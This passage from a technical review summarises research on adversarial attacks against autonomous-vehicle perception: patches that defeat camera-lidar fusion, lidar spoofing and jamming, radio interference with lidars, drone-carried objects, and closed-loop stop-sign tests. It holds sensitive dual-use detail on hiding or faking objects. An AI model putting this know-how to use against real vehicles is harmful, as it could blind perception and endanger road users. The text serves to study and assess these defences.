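The abstract gives a fall in mean average precision from 0.824 to 0.353 without naming the detector. This is the result for BEVFusion-PKU, the worst affected of the six fused detectors, and not an average across them. Four of the other five showed no meaningful change. (The preprint by Cheng and colleagues covered five fused detectors, and the published version covered six.) BEVFusion-PKU's losses varied by object class, with average precision falling from 0.990 to 0.242 for pedestrians but only from 0.898 to 0.611 for barriers. Although its lidar data was intact, BEVFusion-PKU scored lower than the detector that used no lidar.

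The likely reason is how the two BEVFusion networks use the image. *Understanding the Robustness of 3D Object Detection with Bird's-Eye-View Representations* (2023) describes how networks of this type estimate a depth for each part of the picture and spread the image features through three-dimensional space accordingly. Both BEVFusion networks then start their search for objects from the merged map, whereas TransFusion and DeepInteraction start from lidar features and UVTR from points fixed in training. In the BEVFusion networks, features from a patch on the road can therefore affect the search for a pedestrian several metres away. Cheng and colleagues had predicted the split before running the attack by having software learn which parts of an image each detector was sensitive to. The BEVFusion networks were sensitive to the whole picture, and the other four mainly to the objects themselves.

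Those four were vulnerable to a patch on the object. In a second clip, Cheng and colleagues projected a patch onto about a ninth of the rear of a vehicle driving ahead. The vehicle's detection score, averaged over all six fused detectors, fell from 0.728 to 0.156. Each detector's average score ended below 0.3, the threshold for keeping a detection. The lidar still returned a complete set of points from the vehicle, and detection of everything else in the scene did not change.

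These results are striking but come from very little data. The two clips supplied 375 test frames in total, and each patch was tested on frames from the clip that produced it, so the street was the same and the light was similar. The average score of 0.156 also does not show how often the vehicle reappeared above the threshold for a frame or two, which is what a tracker would need. In a further test, Cheng and colleagues replaced the front images of 30 frames with photographs of a similar scene containing a real patch. The average score of three pedestrians fell from 0.672 to 0.217, but the lidar data still came from the original drive.

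When Cheng and colleagues added random noise to the data, noise in the lidar points did far more harm than noise in the images. An engineer who tested only for ordinary faults would conclude that the camera was less critical and would probably protect the lidar first.

### An object that both sensors record

In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2021) modelled an attack on both camera and lidar, because a real object in the road changes the image and the point cloud together. They simulated an object on the roof of other vehicles and computed how it would look to the camera, accounting for sunlight and nearer things in front of it, and which lidar points it would return. They had full access to the target, MMF, a detector that projects image features into three dimensions and merges them with lidar features. They optimised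 one object for all vehicles in a dataset, so that it did not depend on the particular car or street.

One attempt is one vehicle in one frame. It succeeds if a vehicle that the detector had found disappears, or if a new false object appears somewhere. Tu and colleagues ran the attack on 12,284 vehicles in KITTI and 77,818 in XENITH, a dataset from North American cities. They also optimised the object against one sensor at a time, although both sensors always recorded it:

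| Detector and attack | Success on KITTI | Success on XENITH |
|---|---|---|
| Fused, random object | 7.6% | 9.2% |
| Fused, optimised against lidar | 10.1% | 15.3% |
| Fused, optimised against camera | 28.4% | 49.6% |
| Fused, optimised against both | 34.7% | 49.8% |
| Lidar only, optimised against lidar | 33.2% | 32.6% |

Adding a camera made the detector much harder to attack through its lidar, with success falling from 33% to 10% on KITTI, but it also gave attackers a second sensor to target. Attacks that could use both sensors succeeded about as often against the fused detector as lidar attacks did against the lidar-only detector on KITTI, and considerably more often on XENITH. Random objects, which were not designed to fool the detector, "succeeded" in almost one in ten attempts on XENITH, so much of every other figure in that column may have nothing to do with optimisation.

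Some of the false objects appeared far behind the vehicle that carried the attack. Tu and colleagues trace this to the matching of pixels and lidar points. Two objects 50 metres apart on the road can be next to each other in the image, so if the match is off by a few pixels, image features from the vehicle's roof are assigned to lidar points far down the street. Such mismatches also occur without an attacker. A neural network computes each feature from an area of the image, so an object affects features beyond its own outline. The camera also captures its image almost instantly, while the lidar is still turning. A lidar that turns ten times a second takes 100 milliseconds to complete a sweep, and a vehicle moving at 15 metres per second travels 1.5 metres in that time.

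When Tu and colleagues applied adversarial training, missed vehicles became rare, but false detections declined much less because training does not correct errors in geometry.

### Distance, which a single camera cannot check

A camera reduces three dimensions to two. A point X metres to the side and Z metres ahead appears at

u = fX/Z

pixels from the centre of the image, where f is the focal length in pixels. With f = 1,000, a point 2 metres to the right at a distance of 20 metres appears 100 pixels from the centre, and so does a point 4 metres to the right at 40 metres. All the points that fall inside one object's outline in the image form a pyramid that starts at the camera and extends into the distance. Engineers call it a frustum.

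Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, first added false lidar points to KITTI scenes without regard to the camera images. Three of the four fusion detectors reported the resulting false objects in only about 5% of cases or fewer. The exception was EPNet, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even on the unaltered dataset.

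The researchers then placed the false points inside the frustum of a real vehicle, in front of it or behind it. The camera image shows a car in the same direction as the false points, and because the camera cannot measure distance, its data are consistent with them. In one example, the detector Frustum PointNet received 238 real lidar points from a car and 20 false ones behind it, and located the car at the false position. Frustum PointNet allows only one object per frustum, so creating the phantom also removed the real car.

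The overlap test from late fusion offers only partial protection. Suppose the real car is 25 metres away and a phantom of the same size is exactly in line with it at 32 metres. The phantom's box in the image is 25/32 as wide and as high as the car's, so the IoU is (25/32)² = 0.61, which passes a threshold of 0.5. For a phantom at 45 metres, the IoU drops to 0.31 and the match fails. The test therefore limits how far an attacker can shift an object, but seven metres is still a large error when a vehicle has to judge its braking distance.

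Sources differ on how many systems this attack defeated. Hallyburton and colleagues list eight perception algorithms, three that use only lidar and five that fuse camera and lidar data. Duke University's *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles*, a web page about the same work, gives the number as six because it counts types of architecture. The large experiment on KITTI covered seven of the eight algorithms, and the eighth, Baidu's Apollo driving software, was tested only in simulation.

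The attack is black-box and requires only the real car's approximate position. For each car in the dataset, Hallyburton and colleagues tried many combinations of position and number of false points, up to the 200 achieved in earlier laboratory work, for a total of more than 75 million trials. They counted a car as attackable if at least one combination worked, so the results don't measure how often a single attempt succeeds. By this measure, nearly 100% of cars between 15 and 40 metres away were attackable with a phantom, for all seven detectors. At 35 metres, the attack could also make about half of the real cars vanish, except with EPNet.

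Showing that at least one combination worked is much weaker than showing that the attack works, because an attacker beside a road has to choose one position without knowing which will succeed. If each of 100 combinations had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one would succeed 99.4% of the time. The real success rates for a given combination were often far higher than 5%, and they rose with the distance of the target car.

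An attacker who controls both the camera and the lidar would not need to line up a fake object with a real car. Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, simulated this by pasting the picture of a car or a pedestrian into 400 KITTI scenes and adding matching lidar points at the same place. In 342 scenes (85.5%), the detector reported the phantom with the right label, a confidence above 0.5 and a box that overlapped the intended position. The attack succeeded in 176 of 200 scenes with cars and 166 of 200 with pedestrians, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

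Khan and Hasan present this as the first quantitative evidence that false agreement between sensors can defeat fusion, but the experiment does not support that claim. Their detector is PointPillars, which Hallyburton and colleagues list as a lidar-only algorithm. Khan and Hasan describe a pipeline that attaches image features to the lidar points before PointPillars processes them, but they report no run with the false points alone, so readers cannot tell whether the false image contributed anything. They also copied their phantoms from real objects elsewhere in the dataset, and recognising 88% of realistic copies of cars is what the detector was trained to do. The result is better read as confirming the theoretical point that software relying on agreement between two sensors has no defence once both are false in the same way. It does not show how hard it would be to produce the two signals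 at the right place and within the same few tens of milliseconds.

### How much protection fusion gives

Fusion does help against attacks that target one sensor and ignore the other, as the isolated lidar phantoms showed. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) similarly found that camera-lidar networks that locate objects in the image were usually both more accurate and more robust to attacks on a single sensor than networks with only one sensor. Early fusion was more robust than late fusion, but the two performed about equally after adversarial training.

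This is compatible with Cheng and colleagues' result because the two groups asked different questions. Wang and colleagues compared fused networks with single-sensor ones and found that the fused ones performed better, while Cheng and colleagues tested whether fused networks could still fail and found that they could. In the attack on the vehicle ahead, the camera-only detector lost 90% of its detection score and the fused detectors lost between 69% and 89%. Fusion reduced the damage slightly, but not enough to keep the vehicle's score above the threshold.

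Protection also depends on which sensor the attacker reaches. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran five camera-radar models on nuScenes data, altering one sensor at a time. Two of the models detect objects and three estimate depth. The researchers applied seven kinds of blur and one lens distortion to the camera images. For the radar data, they falsified the distances, removed up to 70% of the points or added up to 50% more.

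For the object detectors, RADIANT and CRN, the most damaging camera alterations cut mAP by about a quarter, from 0.363 to 0.270 for RADIANT and from 0.473 to 0.353 for CRN. The most damaging radar alterations cut it by 4% and 8% respectively. Camera alterations multiplied the average depth error by roughly three to five, while radar alterations raised it by 13% to 21%. Zhou and colleagues explain that these models depend mainly on the camera, which supplies a dense picture, while radar supplies a few scattered points. The detectors generally propose objects from the image and then keep only the radar points that fit a proposal, so they discard false radar points with no counterpart in the image.

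The camera figures probably understate the loss in the direction of travel, because Zhou and colleagues altered only the images from the front camera, one of six on nuScenes vehicles. Under most kinds of strong blur, the two detectors' scores levelled off at about 0.27 and 0.35. This would be expected if the front camera had become useless and the remaining score came from the other five. The loss straight ahead would then be much greater than a quarter.

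The radar figures have the opposite weakness, because neither the blur nor the false radar points came from a search for the most damaging change. As with random noise in the linear model, these tests cannot show that the detectors would withstand a radar attack designed against them. Adding 10% of false radar points even raised both detectors' scores slightly, which suggests that differences of 0.01 are not meaningful in this experiment. The scores without any attack also differ between the camera and radar tests (0.473 and 0.575 for CRN), so only the percentage losses are comparable.

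*Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (Yu, 2023) examined sensor faults rather than attacks and found that current fusion methods inevitably fail when the lidar malfunctions. In principle the camera could still detect objects alone, but in these networks it apparently cannot, because the designers built the rest of the processing around lidar points.

### Which designs fail, and why

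The results make more sense by the path that each sensor's data takes than by the labels early, feature-level and late:

| Design | Tested detectors | Serious failure | Little or no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads image features through a shared map | BEVFusion-PKU, BEVFusion-MIT | Patch on the road or on the object | – |
| Ties image features closely to objects or lidar points | TransFusion, DeepInteraction, UVTR, PointAugmenting | Patch on the object | Patch on the road |
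| Finds the object in the image, then its distance by lidar | Frustum PointNet, Frustum ConvNet | False points in line with a real car | False points elsewhere |
| Relies on the camera, with radar as a supplement | RADIANT, CRN | Blurred image | Unoptimised radar errors |

In each row, the attack succeeded where one sensor alone determined part of the answer. A camera and a lidar both measure an object's direction, so a false direction from one of them can be caught. Only the lidar measures distance accurately, so there is no second accurate measurement to check a falsified distance against. For appearance, many detectors depend on the camera. The lidar records a truck-sized shape, but these detectors need the image to identify it as a truck with high confidence, and a patch can remove that confidence.

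Robustness is therefore better judged by how many sensors independently measure each quantity the vehicle needs, such as direction, distance, speed and type. The total number of sensors is a poor guide. A second camera some distance from the first would add a rough check on distance, and radar would add one on the speed of a phantom that appears to accelerate.

X-Racer, the software that drives the buggy, is closest to PointAugmenting in this table, since both attach information from the image to lidar points. If X-Racer responds to patches in the same way, a patch beside the parked truck would do little, while a patch on the truck might change its label. The truck's lidar points would still be in X-Racer's map, so the error would be to mistake the truck for vegetation, not to miss it. The outcome would then depend on how much risk the planner assigns to a block of vegetation three metres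 high. This is a prediction, since nobody has published such a test on X-Racer.

Researchers in this area have studied late fusion less, because the networks that score highest on public benchmarks merge features. Cheng and colleagues expect the outcome of a camera attack on a late-fusion system to depend on how much weight its designers gave each sensor.

### Images from aircraft, thermal cameras and imaging radar

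Armed forces also use automatic recognition on aerial and satellite photographs, infrared images and synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images. SAR builds a picture from the radio echoes that a moving aircraft or satellite collects along its path. None of the fusion experiments above used such images, so their success rates may not apply to them. However, the physics of each sensor shows which results from the road experiments are least likely to hold.

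Resolution changes most between drone and satellite images. A car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide covers about 3,240 pixels in a photograph from a low-flying drone where each pixel spans 5 centimetres. At 30 centimetres per pixel, which is typical of a very good satellite image, the car covers 90. A one-square-metre panel printed with an adversarial pattern shrinks from 400 pixels to about 11 and loses most of its detail. For a given camera, doubling the altitude doubles the width of ground that each pixel spans, so an object covers a quarter as many pixels. A success rate measured at one altitude is therefore valid only for a narrow range around it. Objects without a pattern also become harder to recognise at higher altitudes, so a fair test has to report how often the detector misses them at each altitude.

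A camera on an approaching road vehicle views a patch from roughly the same direction as the patch grows larger in the image, whereas an aircraft can pass the patch on any side. A flat panel on a roof appears at full size from directly above and at half its height when the camera looks from 60 degrees off the vertical. A panel on the side of a vehicle is invisible from directly above. Datasets of overhead images often contain only near-vertical views, so tests on them would miss the effect of viewing angle.

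A thermal camera records emitted heat, so a pattern of two colours that contrast strongly in daylight is invisible to it if both are equally warm. Thermal contrast also changes with the sun, the wind and whether the engine has been running, so a recording shows only one state of a target, which may look quite different an hour later.

In a SAR image, brightness depends on a surface's shape, material and orientation, and turning a vehicle by a few degrees can change its appearance considerably. Ordinary printing ink has almost no effect on the radar echo. When a researcher changes individual pixels of a SAR image in software, the result may be something no physical object could produce. Such an experiment mainly represents an attacker who has already broken into the data link or the image archive, which is a legitimate threat but a different one from an attacker who places a painted panel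 in a field.

These differences suggest that combining an ordinary camera with infrared or SAR would make a printed pattern easier to notice, because the pattern would appear in only one of the images.

### What a recording leaves out

Software can insert signals into a recording even if no equipment could deliver them to a real sensor. Khan and Hasan inserted the finished picture and points, and acknowledge that sunlight, reflective surfaces and the vehicle's motion would interfere with a real projection. Hallyburton and colleagues inserted no more points than real lasers had been shown to produce, but they report that nobody had yet fully demonstrated the aiming needed when attacker and victim move relative to each other. Tu and colleagues left out shadows, transparency and reflective materials. Such omissions usually favour the attacker in the simulation, but a shiny surface that nobody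 modelled might also confuse a lidar further.

Most of these scores treat each frame separately, so they are not enough to calculate how likely an attack is to defeat a tracker, which uses several frames. Suppose a tracker drops an object after five missed frames in a row, and an attack hides the object in 80% of frames. If the frames were independent, the chance of missing all of any given five would be 0.8⁵, or 33%. But the view barely changes in a tenth of a second, so a patch that fools the detector in one frame will probably still fool it that soon afterwards, and the true chance could be close to 80%.

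Hallyburton and colleagues followed their attack through a common type of tracker. In a scene with a stationary car 35 metres away, they added false points in ten successive steps over two seconds, so that the car seemed to accelerate towards the victim vehicle. The detector and the tracker's consistency check let eight of the ten through, and the tracker then predicted a collision about one second later. This is better evidence than a single-frame score, but it comes from one chosen scene and ends with a prediction, because a vehicle in recorded data cannot respond to the attack. The same limit applies to Cheng and colleagues' experiment with a patch on the road. The vehicle was waiting at a traffic light, so missing a pedestrian had no consequences until the vehicle moved off.

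Perhaps the largest gap between these experiments and military use is the attacker's knowledge of the target model, since an army would usually have to rely on transfer from a substitute. Tu and colleagues tested a similar case by using the object optimised on one dataset to attack the detector for the other. On XENITH, the KITTI object succeeded in 16.9% of attempts, compared with 49.8% for the XENITH object and 9.2% for a random one. On KITTI, the XENITH object succeeded in 18.2% of attempts, compared with 34.7% for the KITTI object and 7.6% for a random one. After subtracting the random success rate, about a fifth of the effect transferred to XENITH and about two fifths to KITTI, even though the two detectors were versions of the same design.

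## Physical experiments with objects and false signals

A physical attacker can only put something in the scene or send energy into the sensor, whereas a researcher can edit a recording. A physical attack also has to keep working while the vehicle approaches, the light changes and the sensor filters its data.

### Designing for distance, angle and light

Printers cannot reproduce every colour, and ink looks different in sun and shade. Lidar also records fewer points on an object that is farther away. A lidar with beams two degrees apart, measuring every 0.2 degrees as it turns, records about 80 points on a board half a metre wide and a metre high at 7 metres, but only about five at 30 metres. A two-centimetre dent in the board might change the detector's output at 7 metres and have no effect at 30. But five points may be too few for the detector to find even an undamaged board, so a physical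 test needs an unmodified object at the same positions for comparison.

Researchers allow for this variation by optimising the object over many simulated situations at once, a method called expectation over transformation. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, used it to design an object that both sensors would miss. In simplified form, they solved

min over S′ of the average over t in T of [ L(t(S′)) + λR(S′) ]

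S′ is the altered object, and t is a transformation, such as a rotation or a shift along the road, drawn from a set T. L measures the detectors' confidence that an object is present. R penalises rough surfaces, which are hard to print, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. A constraint also limits how far each point on the surface may move from its original position.

Averaging success over positions leads the search to an object that works fairly well everywhere rather than one that works perfectly in a single spot. An object that always escapes detection at 10 metres but never at 9 or 11 has an average success of 33%, so it ranks below one that succeeds 80% of the time at all three distances. Cao and colleagues tested the effect in software at random positions between 5 and 35 metres. Both sensors missed the object in about 96% of cases, compared with about 80% when the object was designed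 without averaging.

The method prepares an object only for the situations that T covers. Cao and colleagues included rotations and shifts along the ground in T, but not rain, mud or low sun.

### One printed object against camera and lidar

Cao and colleagues attacked the late fusion in two open-source driving systems, Apollo and Autoware, with full knowledge of the models. They counted an attack as successful only when the camera model and the lidar model both missed the object, because then no rule for combining detections could recover it. They started from everyday objects and moved each point on the surface by at most two centimetres along each of the three axes. The points moved about 3.4 centimetres on average.

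In the main software test, the researchers placed each object 7 metres ahead of the vehicle in 100 KITTI scenes, a distance they give as the braking distance at 25 miles (40 kilometres) per hour. Both models missed the altered traffic cone and bench in every scene, and a child's toy car in 91% to 97% of scenes, depending on the models. Random dents of similar average size hid the cone in only 8% of scenes, so nearly all of the effect came from optimising the shape.

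Objects designed for one pair of models also defeated other pairs about 75% of the time. This is a much higher transfer rate than Tu and colleagues found between their two datasets, but the comparison makes the attack seem more transferable than it is. The four pairs combined two lidar models with two camera models, so one of the two models stayed the same in eight of the twelve possible transfers.

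Cao and colleagues also ran two physical tests and one in a driving simulator:

| Test | Sensors | Altered object missed | Ordinary object missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cone added to recorded scenes | Camera and lidar | 100 of 100 scenes | None, by selection |
| Full-size cube on a road | Lidar only | 107 of 108 frames | 15 of 99 frames |
| Small cone on a model road | Camera and lidar | 18 of 20 positions | 1 of 20 positions |
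| Cone in a simulator at 30 km/h | Camera and lidar | 100 of 100 runs | 0 of 100 runs |

The full-size test is strong evidence that a printed shape can defeat a real lidar and its detector. It did not test fusion, because the researchers lost access to the car before they could test the camera. The cube was 75 centimetres wide and the target was an older Apollo model. A person drove the car past the cube on one quiet road, at an unreported speed. The 108 frames come from a few drives and resemble each other, so they are much weaker evidence than 108 separate trials.

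The test on the model road is the only one in which a physical object faced both sensors. Cao and colleagues printed the cone at 1:6.67 scale, recorded it with a phone camera and a real lidar about 45 centimetres away, and then enlarged the lidar data to full size. The attack succeeded at 18 of 20 positions, which would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 68% to 99% even if the positions were independent. The positions correspond to 3 to 3.5 metres on a real road, but a car at 25 miles per hour needs 7 metres to brake. A car that first detected the cone at that range would hit it anyway, so the test doesn't cover the distances at which detection matters most.

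Enlarging the data also enlarges the lidar's errors. A ranging error of one centimetre on the scale model becomes 6.7 centimetres at full scale, about twice the largest total shift allowed in the software test. Scaling alone can't explain the result, because the ordinary cone went through the same process and both models together missed it only once. But scaling makes it hard to tell how the adversarial cone would perform at full size.

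In *Poster*, a later summary of the study, Cao, Wang and colleagues report that they had informed 31 companies by January 2022 and that 18 had replied and begun to investigate. They don't report what the companies found.

### Adding radar

*Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to three sensors. The researchers equipped a Lincoln MKZ car with camera, lidar and radar and tried to hide another vehicle in front of it. Their object had a colour pattern that disturbed the camera model and a smooth reflective surface that weakened the radar echo from the vehicle behind it. It also added lidar points at positions where the detector was sensitive to them. Two drones each carried one object at positions the researchers had worked out in simulation.

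The score was the share of frames in which at least one of the three sensors detected the vehicle, which is a demanding test for the attacker because a single sensor's detection counts against the attack. Zhu and colleagues report that two small objects hid the vehicle continuously. Their poster about the work, for the security conference NDSS, gives no number of trials, distance, speed or success rate, so it supports the claim that such an attack is possible but does not show how reliable it is. Khan and colleagues classify the attack as white-box.

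The drones make the attack flexible, but they are harder to keep in position than a cone on the road. If both cars are moving, each drone has to stay between them despite wind and turbulence from the cars.

### False laser pulses and newer lidars

An attacker can send light straight into the lidar instead of placing an object. A false pulse that arrives with the right delay produces a false point. An attacker who returns each pulse on arrival can't create a false point closer than their own position, because the light has already travelled that far. To create a nearer one, the attacker must predict when the lidar will fire and send the false pulse before the real one reaches them.

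Newer lidars make their pulses harder for an attacker to predict. Some vary the timing of their pulses at random. A hypothetical random shift of up to 100 nanoseconds would scatter the false points over 15 metres. Others use pulse fingerprinting, giving their pulses a changing signature and rejecting echoes that lack it. Manufacturers introduced such features partly to stop nearby lidars from interfering with each other.

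Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, tested nine lidars from both the older and newer generations. Earlier spoofing research had relied almost entirely on one older model, the Velodyne VLP-16. With improved equipment, Sato and colleagues added more than 6,000 false points to the VLP-16's data, compared with about 200 in earlier work, and arranged them in chosen shapes such as a car or a person. They found that an attacker could produce a chosen shape only on the VLP-16.

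That result weakens several dataset studies. Hallyburton and colleagues found nearly every car between 15 and 40 metres attackable, but they assumed that the attacker could place points precisely. Sato and colleagues list that attack among those that depend on this ability. The finding about fusion software is still valid, but nobody has shown that an attacker could deliver the necessary points to the eight other sensors.

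Newer lidars were much worse at resisting attacks that hide objects. An attacker can flood the receiver with rapid pulses, which requires no prediction, so that the real echoes are lost among false ones. Sato and colleagues used this method to remove more than 5,000 points from a 10-by-10-metre area, enough to cover five cars. An older hiding method that depended on prediction failed on the newer sensors, but flooding worked about as well on them as the older method had on the VLP-16. Missing points are dangerous because a lidar that receives no echo registers the space as empty (Kim and Kaur, 2024, *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception*).

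Sato and colleagues wrote that timing randomisation and fingerprinting may protect less than expected. IoT World Today's *Self-Driving Tech Vulnerable to Attack, Study Finds* was less cautious, summarising their study as showing that newer lidars effectively deter fake objects. The study also found that the vulnerability of the same detector design could vary considerably with its training data, so a result for one trained model may not hold for the next version.

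Flooding may at least be easy to notice. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes the resulting point cloud as close to random noise, from which software cannot recover the scene. Software can still recognise that a whole sector has turned to noise, and a vehicle could slow down in response, whereas a phantom shaped like a car gives no such warning.

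### Range and speed

The strongest objection to laser attacks was long that they are hard to aim from a distance. A lidar 10 centimetres wide spans less than 0.06 degrees when seen from 100 metres away, and if it is on a moving car, the attacker also has to track it. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of physical attacks on lidar, describes experiments in which the attacker's vehicle reduced this problem by moving at about the same speed as the victim's.

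Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, built equipment that finds and follows the lidar from the roadside. On a private road, a car carrying the target lidar drove towards a pedestrian standing beside the lane. The researchers ran the test four times at each of six speeds from 10 to 60 kilometres per hour. At 60 kilometres per hour, the attack that hides objects had a success rate of at least 96% until the car was 20 metres away, which they give as the braking distance. The attack began from as far as 110 metres away. It worked even with pulse fingerprinting, although the attacker then needed to know roughly when the lidar scans each direction.

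This closes much of the gap Hallyburton and colleagues identified when they reported that nobody had fully demonstrated aiming at a moving target. However, the test included only 24 runs on one smooth road, and a buggy bouncing over rough ground at the same speed would be harder to follow. In a separate test, the researchers attacked a small driverless vehicle running Autoware, but only at night and at no more than 15 kilometres per hour. Its object detection used lidar alone, so neither test shows what a camera would have contributed.

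### Radio interference

Any wire can act as an antenna. A strong radio signal induces a small voltage in a sensor's circuits, and the electronics may read this voltage as a measurement. Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *PhantomLiDAR*, tried this on five commercial lidars, three that rotate and two that steer their beam with a tiny moving mirror. They produced four effects:

- errors of up to 10 centimetres in the measured distances
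- the loss of some or all points
- false points at chosen positions
- a complete shutdown

The shutdown attack exploits a safety function. A lidar monitors its own temperature, voltage and motor, and switches off when a reading suggests a serious fault, partly because a beam stuck in one place could injure eyes. Interference with these internal sensors can make a healthy lidar switch off, and someone then has to restart it by hand. Jin and colleagues report shutting down the rotating VLP-16 and the RS-M1, which uses a moving mirror. Manufacturers shield their lidars and test them for electromagnetic compatibility, but that did not prevent these effects.

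Jin and colleagues needed no access to the perception model, but they assumed that the attacker knows which lidar the vehicle carries and can experiment on a similar one beforehand. An army might be able to do this if the lidar is sold commercially, but less easily if it was made for a military vehicle.

They put more than 16,000 false points into the VLP-16's data and describe this as five times the best laser result. But Sato and colleagues reached 6,000 points with lasers, which makes the advantage less than threefold. The two groups may have been spinning the lidar at different speeds, which changes how many points it records in each turn.

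The radio attack's main weakness is its short range. Jin and colleagues hid an object from 5 metres away, while the laser attack worked from 110 metres. Received power falls with the square of the distance from the antenna, so the same effect at 50 metres would require about 100 times the power. But the radio attack doesn't require precise aiming. Jin and colleagues also tried it on moving targets, though they describe those experiments only as tests of feasibility.

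Researchers have attacked other sensors in related ways. A suitably altered copy of a radar's signal creates a phantom object or makes a real car appear to move at the wrong speed. Projected light can add shapes to a camera image, and sound can disturb a camera enough to blur its images. Khan and colleagues list seven studies of radar alone; five used radio signals and two used objects.

### How much evidence there is

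Khan and colleagues' review covers 48 studies, of which 17 concern cameras, 17 lidar, seven radar and seven fused systems. The attacks target sensor input in 41 studies, the processing that follows in seven and the fusion step in six, with some studies counted more than once. Thirty-three studies include no real-world test, so most of the evidence comes from datasets and simulators.

There is even less evidence on attacks against several sensors at once. The review's table lists only four such studies. Tu and colleagues worked in software, and the table gives no real-world conditions for a study of lidar and satellite navigation. The other two were physical experiments, in which Cao and colleagues tested 20 positions on a model road and Zhu and colleagues used two drones. The review covers road vehicles and papers published from 2019 to 2025, so it may miss work on drones or unpublished military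 tests.

Khan and colleagues conclude that fusion gives attackers new openings and that attackers exploit the redundancy meant to provide safety. But they also say that such studies are scarce because researchers need expensive equipment and must synchronise their interference across sensors. An attacker would face the same obstacles.

Sensor fusion can make an attack harder or easier, depending on the error the attacker wants to cause. Suppose attacks on camera and lidar each work 80% of the time, independently, and the vehicle accepts an object that either sensor reports. The chance of hiding an object falls from 80% with one sensor to 64% with two, because both attacks must succeed, and to 51% if the vehicle adds an equally vulnerable radar. The chance of creating a phantom object rises from 80% to 96% with two sensors, because one successful attack is enough.

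A single physical object changes the image and the point cloud together, so the attacker doesn't have to synchronise separate signals. The attacker must instead design one shape in advance that defeats both models, and in most published attacks had full access to them. Fusion therefore seems to protect better against coordinated signals than against a well-designed object.

Khan and colleagues' demonstration does little to support the broader claim. As in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, they inserted matching images and lidar points into KITTI recordings. They acknowledge that real infrared light would have to get past the filters in automotive cameras, and that real lidar spoofing needs precise timing. Cheng and colleagues' road patch supports the claim better. It sharply lowered the scores of two fused detectors but would hardly have affected one that used only lidar, so adding a camera did create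 a vulnerability in that case.

A second sensor has helped to detect false signals that mislead robots about their position. Many robots locate themselves by matching each lidar scan to a map or to earlier scans, and false points can shift the match. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) presents the first real-world attack of this kind on a robot travelling a long distance. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) developed a version that also works in cities and indoors, where earlier attempts had often failed because there were many distinct surfaces. They then detected the attack by checking the lidar's result against an inertial unit, which a laser aimed at the lidar doesn't affect. If the scans indicate a sudden two-metre move sideways but the inertial unit has registered no sideways acceleration, the scans are probably wrong.

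## Tests of whole systems in simulators and on commercial products

Most of the experiments described so far ended when a detector made an error. Such an error may not cause a collision, because the vehicle usually also has a tracker that uses earlier detections and a planner that leaves room to brake, and sometimes a person can intervene. To find out whether an attack succeeds despite these safeguards, researchers have to run the whole system and measure what the vehicle does.

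### Why hiding 90% of frames may not be enough

Suppose an attack hides an object in 90% of camera frames, and the tracker drops an object only after ten misses in a row. If the frames were independent, the probability of missing the object in ten given consecutive frames would be 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. But the attack usually has more than one chance during an approach. Over three seconds at ten frames a second, the probability of at least one run of ten misses would be about 87%.

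Consecutive frames look alike, so the true chance for a given run can be well above 35%. The order of the misses can also matter more than their number. Suppose the detector finds the object in three of those 30 frames. If they are the 10th, 20th and 30th, the longest run of misses is nine, and the tracker never drops the object. If they are the first three, the tracker drops the object during the 27 misses that follow. If they are the last three, the vehicle may detect the object too late to stop.

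Attackers can also exploit a tracker's memory. Li and colleagues list an attack called Tracker Hijacking, which alters only a few frames but causes long-lasting tracking errors. If a few false positions lead a tracker to estimate that a car is moving sideways, it may keep predicting that movement after the false images stop.

Testing such effects properly requires a closed loop, in which the vehicle's decisions change what its sensors record next. Even without an attack, the results can differ from those of an open-loop test, which uses a fixed recording. *DriveE2E* (2025) used both kinds of test to score successive training versions of UniAD, a network that plans a car's path from camera images. The open-loop error, measured as distance from the recorded path, followed a different trend from the closed-loop success rate. Test platforms such as *MetAdv* (2025) can close the loop with software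 alone, with real hardware or with a real vehicle connected to a simulated world.

### Stop signs in a simulator

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) re-examined three published attacks that use printed patterns to hide stop signs from a camera. They printed the signs at full size, filmed them from 45 down to 4 metres away, and measured how often four detectors found them at each distance. In a simulator, a car then drove towards a stop line at 25, 30 or 35 miles per hour (40 to 56 kilometres per hour) while software deleted detections of the sign to match the measured rates. The car used a standard tracker and a planner from Apollo. They ran each setting ten times.

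Averaged over all distances, the attacks hid the sign in 5% to 71% of frames, depending on the detector. None of them made the car cross the stop line in any setting where it stopped reliably without an attack. At 30 miles per hour the car needs about 15 metres to brake, and one detector still found the altered sign in 90% of frames between 15 and 20 metres. The attack on this detector worked mainly at longer range, where the car still had time to detect the sign and stop.

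The 71% figure also greatly overstates the attack's effect. It is the result for YOLO v2, an older detector that never found even an ordinary stop sign beyond 20 metres. Averaged the same way, YOLO v2's miss rate for the ordinary sign was 66%, so the attack added only about five percentage points.

Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to work between the distance at which the detector first sees the sign and the distance at which the car must brake:

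| Detector | Frames hidden, before and after redesign | Runs with a violation after redesign (none before) |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 71%, 88% | 100% at 25 mph |
| YOLO v3 | 53%, 70% | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 mph |
| YOLO v5 | 41%, 62% | 10% at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph, 100% at 35 mph |

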